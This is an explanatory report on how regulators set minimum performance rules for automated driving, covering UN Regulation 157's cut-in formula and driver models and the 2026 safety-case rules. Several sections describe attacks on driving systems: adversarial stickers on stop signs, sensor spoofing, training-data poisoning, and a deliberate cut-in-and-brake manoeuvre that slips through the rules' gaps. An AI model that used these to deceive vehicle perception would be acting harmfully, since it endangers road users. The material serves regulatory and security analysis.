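# Minimum performance requirements for automated driving, and how robustness to attack could be specified

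## What a minimum performance requirement is, and what counts as an attack

A minimum performance requirement for automated driving is a rule that sets how well a vehicle must drive itself before a manufacturer may sell it or an operator may run it on public roads. Vehicle law already sets minimums for brakes, tyres, lamps and seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, says its standards "set a threshold of performance" (NHTSA, 2020). For most of the car's history these thresholds covered the machine, and a licensed person did the driving. Software now does some of the driving, so regulators need a threshold for that too. The UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global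 rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A minimum requirement for automated driving raises a problem that hardly arises for tyres, because people can deliberately try to make a car drive badly and can choose where, when and how to do it. Whether the requirement can cover these attacks, as it covers fog or a burst tyre, depends partly on the type of requirement and partly on the type of attack.

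### The system and the driving task

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this task to include steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others by lamp, horn or gesture. It excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip. Some of these functions, such as braking for a sudden hazard, work within milliseconds, while others, such as choosing a lane or judging a gap in traffic, take seconds. An attacker may target either kind, for example by using a phantom obstacle to trigger the brakes or a false lane closure to disrupt manoeuvre planning.

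Many cars that seem to drive themselves have no ADS in this sense. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, by the standards bodies ISO and SAE International (available from iTeh Standards), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the system controls steering, speed or both while a human supervises it and does the rest. The term ADS applies from Level 3 upwards. A Level 3 system does all the driving but may signal a person to take over, and it must keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal. A Level 4 or 5 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. The level matters when judging an attack, because an attentive driver in a Level 2 car may correct the error if the system misreads a sign, while a Level 4 car may have nobody in it.

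The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an ADS is designed to work, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. One system may drive only in dense motorway traffic and hand back control when the jam clears. Another may carry passengers anywhere in a mapped city centre but not outside it. The ODD keeps minimum requirements reasonable, since a car that never drives at night need not pass a night test. It also lets the manufacturer lawfully avoid difficult conditions, for example by excluding snow if the cameras fail in it.

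### Approval before sale, or checks after it

Countries differ over who decides that a vehicle meets the minimum. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, an authority examines a vehicle design before sale and approves it if it meets the rules. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency's compliance office buys new cars from ordinary dealers each year, sends them to independent laboratories for testing and investigates apparent failures, which may lead to a recall. NHTSA argues in *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* that self-certification spares manufacturers the lengthy tests that type approval involves and brings new technology to market quickly.

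The choice limits what a requirement can look like. An approval authority can read the manufacturer's documents, ask for more and use its judgement before it signs. In the United States, the manufacturer must decide alone whether its car complies, and NHTSA must be able to show later that it does not, so both need a test with a definite result. The law firm Sidley Austin notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that federal law requires the American standards to be specific and objective. A requirement that works in one system may therefore be unusable in the other.

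### Three ways to write a minimum

The most familiar form is a pass mark, a stated result that a system must reach in a defined test. For example: at 50 km/h, the car must stop short of a dummy pedestrian that steps out 40 metres ahead. Anyone with a test track can check the result, and two laboratories should agree on it. But the pass mark covers only the test. A car that stops for the dummy at 40 metres may still fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair. (UN Regulation 157, for lane keeping on motorways, takes its pass mark from a driver model, a set of equations that computes how a reference human driver would react.)

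Regulators can instead set requirements for the manufacturer's procedures. For example, they can require the manufacturer to investigate every reported malfunction and show an auditor what it changed. Such procedures and the organisation that runs them make up a safety management system. This approach covers hazards that nobody has yet written a test for, but it gives less assurance about any particular car, because a well-run company can still build a poor one.

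A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough for its stated use. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at night, argue that the car's laser sensor needs no daylight, and supply the results of night trials as evidence. The manufacturer chooses much of the evidence, and an assessor decides whether it is enough. This approach suits a machine that meets more situations than any test programme could list, but it moves the difficulty from testing the machine to judging the evidence, and two competent assessors may disagree.

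Real rules mix the three, but the balance has been moving away from pass marks. A March 2026 UN session report, excerpted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), describes the new UN rules as relying more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests.

### Four kinds of attack

An attack is a deliberate act meant to make a driving system perceive or do the wrong thing. One kind of attack is intrusion into the car's software or into the messages it exchanges with the outside. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an early case from 2014, when security researchers showed that they could take control of a widely sold car over the internet. An intruder might also corrupt the data the manufacturer uses to train later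 versions of the software, and the next update would then carry the fault to many cars at once.

An attacker who cannot get into the car's computer can alter an object on the road instead. Staff at the Joint Research Centre placed a sticker on a stop sign, and a sign-recognition system classified the sign as the end of a speed limit. Sensor spoofing feeds a false signal to a camera, radar, satellite receiver or lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, without altering the computer or the road. The car may then detect an obstacle that isn't there or mistake which street it is on.

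People can also exploit the car's caution without any equipment. For example, someone can stand in front of a driverless car, confident that it will not run them over, and keep it from moving. The sensors work correctly and the software behaves as its designers intended, but this is still an attack because the person means to make the car do the wrong thing, such as block a junction or keep its passengers where they do not want to be. A requirement that dealt only with deception would not cover it.

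An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model misreads it. A model identifies a stop sign using statistical patterns learned from a large number of pictures, rather than a written definition. A small change that affects the right pattern can therefore make the model give a different answer, while a human still sees a stop sign with a sticker on it. The attacker does not need to know how the model works inside. The Joint Research Centre pointed out that access to its outputs can be enough.

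A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can reach, can spend and wants. For example, the attacker might be a person with no inside knowledge of the software, access to one public street and a hundred euros to spend, who wants cars to run a stop sign. Without a threat model, the claim that a car "resists attack" has no definite meaning, because every car fails against an attacker who can replace its sensors overnight.

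The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the wrong output or behaviour defined in the test. It depends heavily on what the tester counts. Suppose a car approaches an altered sign 50 times and fails to stop 20 times. The attack success rate is 40% if the tester counts approaches. Suppose the camera also takes 100 pictures on each approach, and the software misreads 3,000 of the 5,000 pictures. The rate for the same test is then 60% if the tester counts pictures. Both figures are correct, so a pass mark that set a maximum rate without naming the unit would mean very little.

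### Snow on the sign, or a sticker

A driverless car may fail to stop at a stop sign because snow hides the sign, or because somebody has put a sticker on it that makes the software read it as something else. The two failures look the same to a bystander, but they are different problems for anyone writing a requirement.

Snow hides stop signs at a rate that can be estimated. Suppose it hides the sign on one approach in 10,000, and the car fails to stop on one in ten of those. Snow then causes one missed stop in 100,000 approaches. A regulator can compare that figure with the record of human drivers, or require the manufacturer to improve it tenfold. For very rare conditions, such a rate still exists, although measuring it takes an enormous amount of driving.

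The sticker has no useful frequency of this sort. Its exact pattern would almost never appear on a sign by accident, so it has almost no effect on any average over natural driving. But an attacker can test designs in private until one works, put it on a sign, and use it again at another junction the next day. Because cars of one model usually run the same software, a design that defeats one of them will probably defeat many.

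A little notation makes the difference plain. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a car meets condition $x$, and $L(x)$ the harm that results if it does. The expected harm from natural conditions is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,L(x),$$

so a terrible outcome adds little if its probability is small enough. An attacker who can bring about any condition in some set $A$, and who wants to do as much harm as possible, picks the worst:

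$$\max_{x \in A} L(x).$$

The expression no longer contains a probability. The remaining choice is the set $A$, which a threat model in effect describes. A car with an excellent record in ordinary traffic may therefore offer little protection against attack, because errors that are arbitrarily rare in ordinary traffic can still be easy for an attacker to find.

The second formula overstates the attacker's power. Real attackers have limited time, stickers peel, and a design that works from one angle may fail from another. Deliberate acts also have some statistics, such as those insurers use to price burglary cover. But unlike snowfall, which doesn't depend on how engineers design the car, burglary depends on the locks, and its rate can change within a week if somebody publishes a way to open a common one.

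Limiting the ODD also helps less against attacks than against natural hazards. A manufacturer can exclude heavy snow and design the ADS to stop when snow begins to fall, because falling snow is easy to detect. Excluding altered signs would achieve much less, because the car would have to recognise that a sign was altered to know that it had left its ODD.

Legal definitions written with natural hazards in mind rest on the same assumption, and two from the European Commission don't mention attackers. In 2022 the Commission defined the "critical scenarios" for an ADS partly by their "exceptionally low probability of occurrence", with heavy rain and low sun among the examples. Its definition of operational safety also covers foreseeable misuse and errors by other road users, which might include the person who stands in front of the car.

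### Why safety and security have separate rules

Safety engineering for cars originally focused on parts that break and designs that fall short. Its typical remedy is a backup. If two sensors each fail independently once in a thousand hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. This calculation doesn't hold against an attacker who understands the design and can disable both sensors together. Security engineering developed in computers and networks to deal with such attackers. For a long time it had little to do with cars, because cars had few connections an attacker could use. As manufacturers added software and internet links, security specialists brought their own methods, and the industry wrote security standards in addition to its existing safety standards.

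The two sets still measure risk differently. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of a car's electronics, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, by exposure (how often the relevant situation arises) and by controllability (whether a driver could still prevent the harm). Under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, they rate a threat by its impact and by how feasible the attack is, so feasibility replaces exposure. Lawmakers also treat the subjects separately and regulate vehicle cybersecurity in its own instrument, UN Regulation 155.

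An altered sign fits neither the safety nor the security tradition well. No part has broken, and nobody has entered the car's computer, so encryption and access controls don't help. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes putting the same perception software through both a safety and a security analysis and comparing the results. One threat in its security analysis is a sticker on a vehicle that causes the software to see an empty road. The paper rates the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the resulting risk as high. Its safety analysis gives crafted inputs that cause a misreading the worst controllability rating, because from Level 4 upwards no driver is there to take over.

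## UN Regulation 157: a driver model as the pass mark

The first UN rules for an ADS took effect in 2021 and cover a fairly narrow task, keeping a car in its lane on a motorway. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without input from the driver, who must take over again when the system signals. That makes it a Level 3 system. It may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system therefore doesn't have to handle junctions or most stop signs, and the main remaining hazard is other vehicles going the same way. Their positions and speeds can be expressed in a few numbers, so a regulator can write the pass mark as a formula.

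The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in practice means dense traffic. In September 2020, before the regulation had taken effect, Germany proposed raising the cap to 130 km/h and allowing lane changes. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, eleven delegations were broadly supportive, while the Swiss expert opposed the higher speed as counterproductive. The amended text, which included both changes, entered into force on 4 January 2023.

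A system that runs faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself when the driver doesn't respond and the car has to stop. It must also detect other road users further ahead, at 150 metres for a top speed of 130 km/h compared with 46 metres for 60 km/h. (At the firm braking of 5 m/s² that the regulation assumes here, a car needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h.) An ordinary lane change must not force a car coming up from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s². If the sensors find nobody behind, the system must assume a car at the edge of their range, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A security engineer would make the same kind of worst-case assumption, but this one covers only what lies beyond the sensors' range, not sensor errors within it.

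### Which collisions the system must avoid

An active ALKS must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Almost any collision is preventable if the car drives slowly enough, so "preventable" needs a reference point, and the regulation uses the competent and careful human driver. It also defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Later UN rules kept the competent and careful human driver as a general standard for automated driving.

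The regulation sets direct requirements for a few situations. At any operating speed, the system must stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked part of its lane. It must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in at close range. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. A separate formula covers cut-ins.

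In all other conditions, the system must keep risks at least as low as a competent and careful human driver could. Annex 3 contains two driver models that "may be taken as guidance" on what such a driver could do. These models are therefore advisory, unlike the cut-in formula, which is binding. An approval authority may depart from them, but the regulation contains few other figures for a human driver's limits.

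### The cut-in formula

If a car travelling at 30 km/h moves from the next lane into the space ahead of an ALKS car travelling at 60 km/h, the ALKS car must slow to 30 km/h before the gap closes, or they will collide. Engineers express the urgency as the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), it is 2.4 seconds.

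The time to collision changes constantly, so the rule fixes a moment at which to measure it: when the intruding car's nearest front tyre crosses a line 0.3 metres inside the ALKS car's lane. The system must avoid the collision if, at that moment,

$$TTC_{\text{LaneIntrusion}} > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the closing speed. The rule has two further conditions. The intruding car must hold a constant speed, lower than that of the ALKS car, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it reaches the line.

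The right-hand side follows from ordinary mechanics. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² removes the closing speed in $v_{rel}/6$ seconds. The closing speed falls steadily to zero during that time, so the gap shrinks by half as much as it would at the full closing speed, which is where the 2 comes from. The 0.35 seconds allow for the time before the brakes take hold.

For a closing speed of 30 km/h, the first term is 8.33 / 12, or 0.69 seconds. Adding 0.35 gives 1.04 seconds, which at 8.33 m/s is a gap of 8.7 metres. The gap shrinks by 2.9 metres before braking starts and by 5.8 metres during it, so with exactly 8.7 metres the bumpers would just meet as the speeds matched. A collision is a failure if the gap is larger than this. With a smaller gap, a collision isn't automatically a failure, but the system must not switch itself off or change its control strategy unreasonably, and the general duty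 to match a careful driver still applies.

| Closing speed | Time to collision at the limit | Gap at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |
| 70 km/h | 1.97 s | 38.3 m |

Unlike a single fixed test, a formula gives a definite answer for every combination of gap and speed. The approval authority chooses which combinations to try on the track, so a manufacturer can't tune the car to one known test. The authority must vary the gap, the closing speed and the sideways speed, and it must include some cut-ins where no braking could prevent a collision.

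### The two driver models

Both models in Annex 3 cover the same three situations: a cut-in; a cut-out, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle; and sudden braking by the car ahead. The modelled drivers can brake but can't steer.

The regulation's "performance model 1" uses thresholds. Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the modelled driver ignores a car in the next lane while its centre stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of that lane. Once the car's centre passes that limit, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds, at a rate (jerk) of 12.65 m/s³, to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The brakes therefore come on after 1.15 seconds and reach full force after 1.75 seconds. The driver brakes for a cut-in only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds,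 and then brakes fully. For a cut-out, the same sequence starts when the car ahead leaves the middle of its lane, and for sudden braking it starts when that car slows at more than 5 m/s².

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* that the regulation doesn't give sources for these values. However, the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background to them.

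"Performance model 2", the Fuzzy Safety Model, grades the risk instead. Fuzzy logic lets a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" be true to a degree between 0 and 1. For a cut-in, the model starts with a sideways check, which compares how long the neighbouring car would take to drift across the space between the cars with how long the ALKS car would take to get completely past it. If the neighbouring car would arrive before the ALKS car is clear (with a margin of 0.1 seconds), the model then assesses the gap ahead.

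It gives that gap two scores. The proactive score ($PFS$) reflects whether the ALKS car could stop in time if the car ahead suddenly braked at 7 m/s². It is 0 if comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough, 1 if even the maximum of 6 m/s² would not, and in between it rises in a straight line as the gap shrinks. The calculation includes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and a 2-metre margin. The critical score ($CFS$) uses the same two braking levels but assumes that the car ahead holds its speed, so it rises above zero only when a collision is close. The two scores determine how hard the modelled driver brakes, in m/s²:

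$$b = \begin{cases} 4 \times PFS & \text{if } CFS = 0 \\ 4 + 2 \times CFS & \text{if } CFS > 0 \end{cases}$$

The braking starts after the reaction time and builds up at the same rate as in the threshold model.

The earlier example, with the ALKS car at 60 km/h and the intruder at 30 km/h, shows the difference. The proactive score starts to rise at a gap of about 46 metres. At 40 metres it is 0.46, which gives gentle braking of 1.8 m/s². Below 33 metres the fuzzy model sets braking at 4 m/s², and it would set the full 6 m/s² if the ALKS car were still at 60 km/h when the gap fell below 12 metres. The driver in the threshold model does nothing until the gap is under 17 metres and then brakes at 7.6 m/s².

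### Sorting scenarios into preventable and unpreventable

To use either model, an engineer simulates a scenario with the modelled driver in place of the ALKS. If the modelled driver avoids the collision, the scenario counts as preventable, and the ALKS must avoid it too. Otherwise it counts as unpreventable. The regulation allows for an ALKS doing better than the modelled driver, since a machine can react faster than a person.

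The results are charted to show whether the modelled driver would avoid a collision at each combination of gap, closing speed and sideways speed. The regulation also grades scenarios by difficulty. Under the threshold model, a scenario is "difficult" if braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent the collision, and "unavoidable" if braking at 7.6 m/s² would not. Under the fuzzy model, a cut-in is difficult once the critical score reaches 0.9. The authority must test the car on both difficult and unavoidable scenarios where they exist. At up to 60 km/h, the threshold model's driver, following two seconds behind, can always avoid hitting a stopped vehicle revealed by a cut-out or a vehicle ahead that brakes suddenly at up to 1 g, so the hard cases at these speeds are mostly cut-ins.

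The threshold model and the binding formula don't always agree. Suppose the intruding car has to move 0.8 metres sideways to get from the edge of its wandering zone to the line where the rule measures the time to collision. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s this takes 0.8 seconds. The modelled driver needs 1.15 seconds to react, so they start braking 0.35 seconds after the car crosses the line. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, this driver needs a gap of about 9.9 metres to avoid a collision. The formula requires the ALKS to avoid one at any gap above 8.7 metres, which is slightly more than the modelled driver could manage.

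At a sideways speed of 2 m/s, the intruder covers the 0.8 metres in 0.4 seconds, the modelled driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after the intruder crosses the line, and the gap needed grows to about 13.2 metres. The formula no longer applies, because a car that started in the middle of its lane has been moving visibly for only about 0.6 seconds, less than the required 0.72. For the fastest cut-ins, the authority has to rely on the general duty and the driver models, and the threshold model is at its slowest in these cases.

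### The dispute over the second model

The fuzzy model came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Mattas, Albano, Dona and colleagues (2022) made the case for it in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. The two models then in the regulation assumed that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. But careful drivers slow down early to avoid emergencies, and a reference driver who does the same can prevent more collisions, which raises the standard for the ALKS. The paper compared the fuzzy model with the two existing ones and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules proposed by industry that also assumes an all-or-nothing reaction. The team found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios and that the fuzzy model classified scenarios from real traffic best.

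The comparison has two weaknesses. The team was judging its own model, and, as Olleja and colleagues note, its data came from drone recordings of everyday driving on German motorways. Such recordings are a good test of whether a model brakes when it shouldn't, but they contain few of the emergencies for which the regulation needs a reference driver.

OICA, which represents carmakers, and CLEPA, which represents their suppliers, raised objections while the amendment was under negotiation. Their *Responses to issues raised during the 2nd ALKS interest group discussion* (March 2021) commented on the idea that a system should react "as good as a human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists the documents that followed. In April the two associations submitted observations on the Commission's alternative way of assessing an ALKS. The Commission replied in May with EC and JRC's *Alternative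 assessment of ALKS performance* (2021), which answered OICA's comments on the additional scenarios and on grading scenarios by how critical they are. On 8 July the associations submitted a paper on their "concerns" with the proposed performance model and another on which decelerations are feasible for an ALKS.

The industry is interested in these points because they affect which collisions a manufacturer's car must avoid. A modelled driver who starts to slow at 46 metres will avoid collisions that one who waits until 17 metres will not, and the car must then avoid them too. Feasible braking also matters, because a reference driver who could brake harder than a real car on a real road would set a standard that nobody could meet.

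The negotiators kept both models and didn't rank them. The same collision can therefore be preventable under the fuzzy model but unpreventable under the threshold model, and the authority may take guidance from either. However, the amended regulation requires the system to show anticipatory behaviour, and its examples include vehicles cutting in.

### How the models compare with real drivers

Until recently nobody had published a check of either model against real emergencies. Olleja and colleagues did so for cut-ins, using SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar for up to three years. A search of its database found 685 critical cut-ins, three of which ended in a crash. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51, leaving out, for example, those in which the driver was distracted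 or steered instead of braking. Olleja's team dropped another 13, mostly because of poor video, leaving 38.

For each of these, the researchers marked the other car's position in the video, partly by hand, and reconstructed its path. They then ran a counterfactual simulation, which replays an event with one thing changed. They removed the human driver's braking, kept the car at the speed it had at that moment, and used one of the models to determine when and how hard to brake. The other car followed its original path regardless of the braking. As a baseline, they ran every event with no braking, and 24 of the 38 ended in a crash.

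| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake (no crash) | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The threshold model crashed in three events in which an ordinary driver had avoided a crash, or one in eight of the events that required any action. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model reacts only to the car's position, and its delay is 1.15 seconds for both a slow drift and a sudden swerve, whereas people respond to urgency and can notice a fast lane change sooner. The human driver braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of the events, but the threshold model did so in 35% of the events in which it braked.

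The fuzzy model never crashed, but it sometimes braked with little cause. In five events it reacted more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. The sideways check helps to explain this. In the example with the 40-metre gap, suppose both cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres apart sideways. The ALKS car needs about 6 seconds to pass the other car completely, but a neighbour drifting towards it at 0.3 m/s would cover the 1.5 metres in 5 seconds. The model therefore treats the drift as a cut-in and brakes, although the neighbour may only be wandering within its lane.

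How much these results prove depends on who the human drivers were. None of them crashed because the researchers had selected near-crashes, but there were only three crashes among the 685 events, so the selection can't have changed much. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) examined other sources of bias in their preprint *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. Two thirds of the drivers in their sample were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers. Most events in the database were found by searching for harsh braking or swerving, which the most careful drivers seldom need. The researchers concluded that their drivers were probably average or somewhat worse.

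If so, the finding against the threshold model is the stronger of the two, because a competent and careful driver should brake earlier than an average one, and this model usually brakes later. The same reasoning partly weakens the finding against the fuzzy model, whose early braking may be careful driving. Only the extreme cases, such as the car two lanes away, count clearly against it. The sample is small and covers only cut-ins on American roads, so it can't show how either model handles a cut-out on a European motorway.

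The two errors also have different consequences for approval. If the reference driver is too slow, some preventable collisions are classed as unpreventable, and an ALKS could be approved even though it crashes where ordinary people don't. A reference driver who is too cautious holds the ALKS to a stricter standard than any human meets. A manufacturer might meet that standard with a car that brakes whenever a vehicle in the next lane drifts slightly, which would annoy its passengers and endanger the traffic behind.

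### Attacks that the models can and cannot measure

The formula and the models contain only positions and speeds, so they treat a deliberate cut-in the same as an accidental one. To that extent they already cover hostile driving, but the conditions attached to the rules leave a gap. Someone who wants to cause a collision, perhaps for the insurance money, can cut in close and then brake. The cut-in formula doesn't apply, because the intruder has not held its speed. The rule on braking by the car ahead doesn't apply either if the cut-in has reduced the gap below the normal following distance. Only the general duty to match a competent and careful driver remains. Excessive caution could also be exploited. If a manufacturer built its ALKS to brake whenever the fuzzy model does, a driver in the next lane could slow it down repeatedly just by drifting towards it.

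Attacks on perception are a bigger problem, because both models assume that the driver has seen the scene correctly. The 0.4 seconds of "risk perception" in the threshold model are a delay, after which the driver knows exactly where the other car is. The fuzzy model treats its input distances and speeds as correct. Neither model can represent a driver who overlooks a car or reacts to one that isn't there. This is a reasonable simplification for modelling attentive humans, who rarely overlook a car in front of them in daylight, but an ALKS may overlook one for reasons that would never affect a person.

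The approval tests use the real sensors. On the track, the car must detect motorcycles and dummy pedestrians at the edges of the neighbouring lanes, and it must not brake hard for a manhole lid or a small branch. On public roads, the authority checks for phantom braking, among other things, over about 15 hours of driving. But the target on the track is a mass-produced vehicle or a soft dummy that looks like one to the sensors. The tests therefore show whether the system recognises ordinary objects that nobody has tried to disguise.

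If somebody alters the appearance of the intruding car so that the ALKS detects it half a second late, the gap shrinks by another 4.2 metres at a closing speed of 30 km/h. A system that could only just avoid a collision after a cut-in at 8.7 metres would now need 12.9. Read literally, the regulation makes no exception for deceived sensors, so a collision after a cut-in at 10 metres would still be a breach, provided the intruder's movement counts as "visible". The driver models would also class this collision as preventable, because the car's appearance is not one of their inputs. However, no test in the regulation would reveal the weakness before the car went on sale.

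False obstacles are harder to assess under the regulation. If a spoofed signal makes the ALKS brake hard when the motorway ahead is clear, any collision will probably come from behind. Neither driver model applies, because no vehicle has cut in, cut out or slowed down. The verbal standard does apply, since a competent and careful human would drive on, but it sets no numerical limit on how often an ALKS may brake for no reason.

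Under the regulation's clause on perception errors, a single perception malfunction in a system where nothing has broken "should not" lead to a hazardous event. The manufacturer must describe how its design ensures this and satisfy the authority that the design is safe. Because the clause covers only a single malfunction, it leaves out an attacker who deceives two sensors together or repeats the deception in every camera image. The regulation separately requires that cyber-attacks not impair the system, and it accepts compliance with UN Regulation 155 as proof. Whether anyone has to examine a disguised car or a false obstacle therefore depends on whether Regulation 155 counts these as cyber-attacks.

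## UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26: a safety case in place of a pass mark

The rules that the UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026 apply well beyond motorways. UN Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that indexes UN working papers. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm briefing, gives Level 3 as the minimum level of automation covered, and the manufacturer chooses the ODD. A formula can determine which cut-ins a car must handle without crashing, but nobody has a formula for a bus crossing a cycle lane or a lorry reversing into a yard. The new rules instead require the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe, and an authority to decide whether the argument is sound.

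### One set of requirements under two treaties

The forum adopted the rules twice because its members belong to two treaties. Regulation 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement, whose parties recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) comes under the 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States and lets each country enforce the rules in its own way. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that Canada's delegate described the idea as adopting the same technical requirements under both agreements. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, welcomed the result as fully harmonised. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, voted for GTR 26 on 24 June 2026, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

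A vote for GTR 26 commits a country to very little. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party should then start its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law, and a party that decides it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation. Sidley adds that countries may keep or adopt stricter rules. GTR 26 therefore binds manufacturers only through the national laws that adopt its text.

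Regulation 185 will have more force, but it is not yet law. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. It won't apply in a country that has objected or given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

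Mutual recognition of approvals matters more for a safety case than for a test of brakes or lamps, because the importing country accepts one team's judgement. In January 2026 the Swiss delegate asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also bind an authority that only receives another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British delegate answered that they bind only the authority that grants the approval. A country can therefore admit a driverless car without employing anyone who could have assessed it.

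### What a manufacturer has to show

The draft of GTR 26 that NHTSA put out for comment in January 2026 requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers in the United States. The more specific duties are also broad. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. If the system can't avoid a collision, it must aim to reduce the severity. In its comments on the draft, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) lists further duties to obey traffic rules, react properly to emergency vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably.

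The system must meet these duties in nominal, critical and failure situations. Driving down a street in normal traffic is nominal, a child running out from between parked cars is critical, and a camera breaking down is a failure. When the system can't carry on, it must bring the car to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition, usually a stop. A Canadian proposal to clarify the term, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), gives stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot as examples. After a collision, the car must stay where it is unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move. The Alliance objects that this assumes an agent will arrive quickly. If the system relies on a person to take over, it must keep checking that this person is awake and correctly seated.

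The assessment also covers the manufacturer's organisation. Its safety management system must cover development, production, deployment and the years afterwards, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company, according to Sidley. It must also pass safety requirements down to suppliers. An auditor might ask who decides that a new software version is ready, and what happened the last time that person rejected one. Consumer Reports values this part of the draft because software changes after approval, so a one-off file would soon be out of date.

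Evidence about the car itself comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover far more situations than the other two, so the draft requires the manufacturer to prove that its simulator is credible. If a real car stops in 34 metres on the track but the simulated one stops in 31, a simulated near miss with less than 3 metres to spare is not evidence that the real car would have stopped in time. The draft even calls for information about the qualifications of the staff who run the simulation tools, which the Alliance considers excessive. Whether a simulator can be used to test attacks on perception depends first on what it feeds to the software. If it supplies a correct list of nearby objects, it can show how the car plans its route, but not whether the car would misread a sign.

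The safety case combines all this with a description of the system, its ODD and its safety concept. The manufacturer must also have the case independently reviewed. The draft leaves open whether the reviewer may work for the same company, and the Alliance wants this allowed if the reviewer works in a separate part of the organisation. The case must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the Alliance found no guidance in the draft on how many scenarios are enough or how to measure foreseeability. It warned that manufacturers would face "an infinite test space". The complaint comes from industry, but the difficulty is real and affects assessors as much as manufacturers.

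After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, each of which must carry a recorder for safety data. It must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, submit short-term reports on these and on lesser but still significant events, and report periodically on wider trends. In the January draft, an injury that needed "medical attention" or damage that required a tow could trigger a report. The Alliance complained that the injury threshold would cover someone who bought a bandage at a pharmacy, and that minor damage to a sensor can leave a car undrivable.

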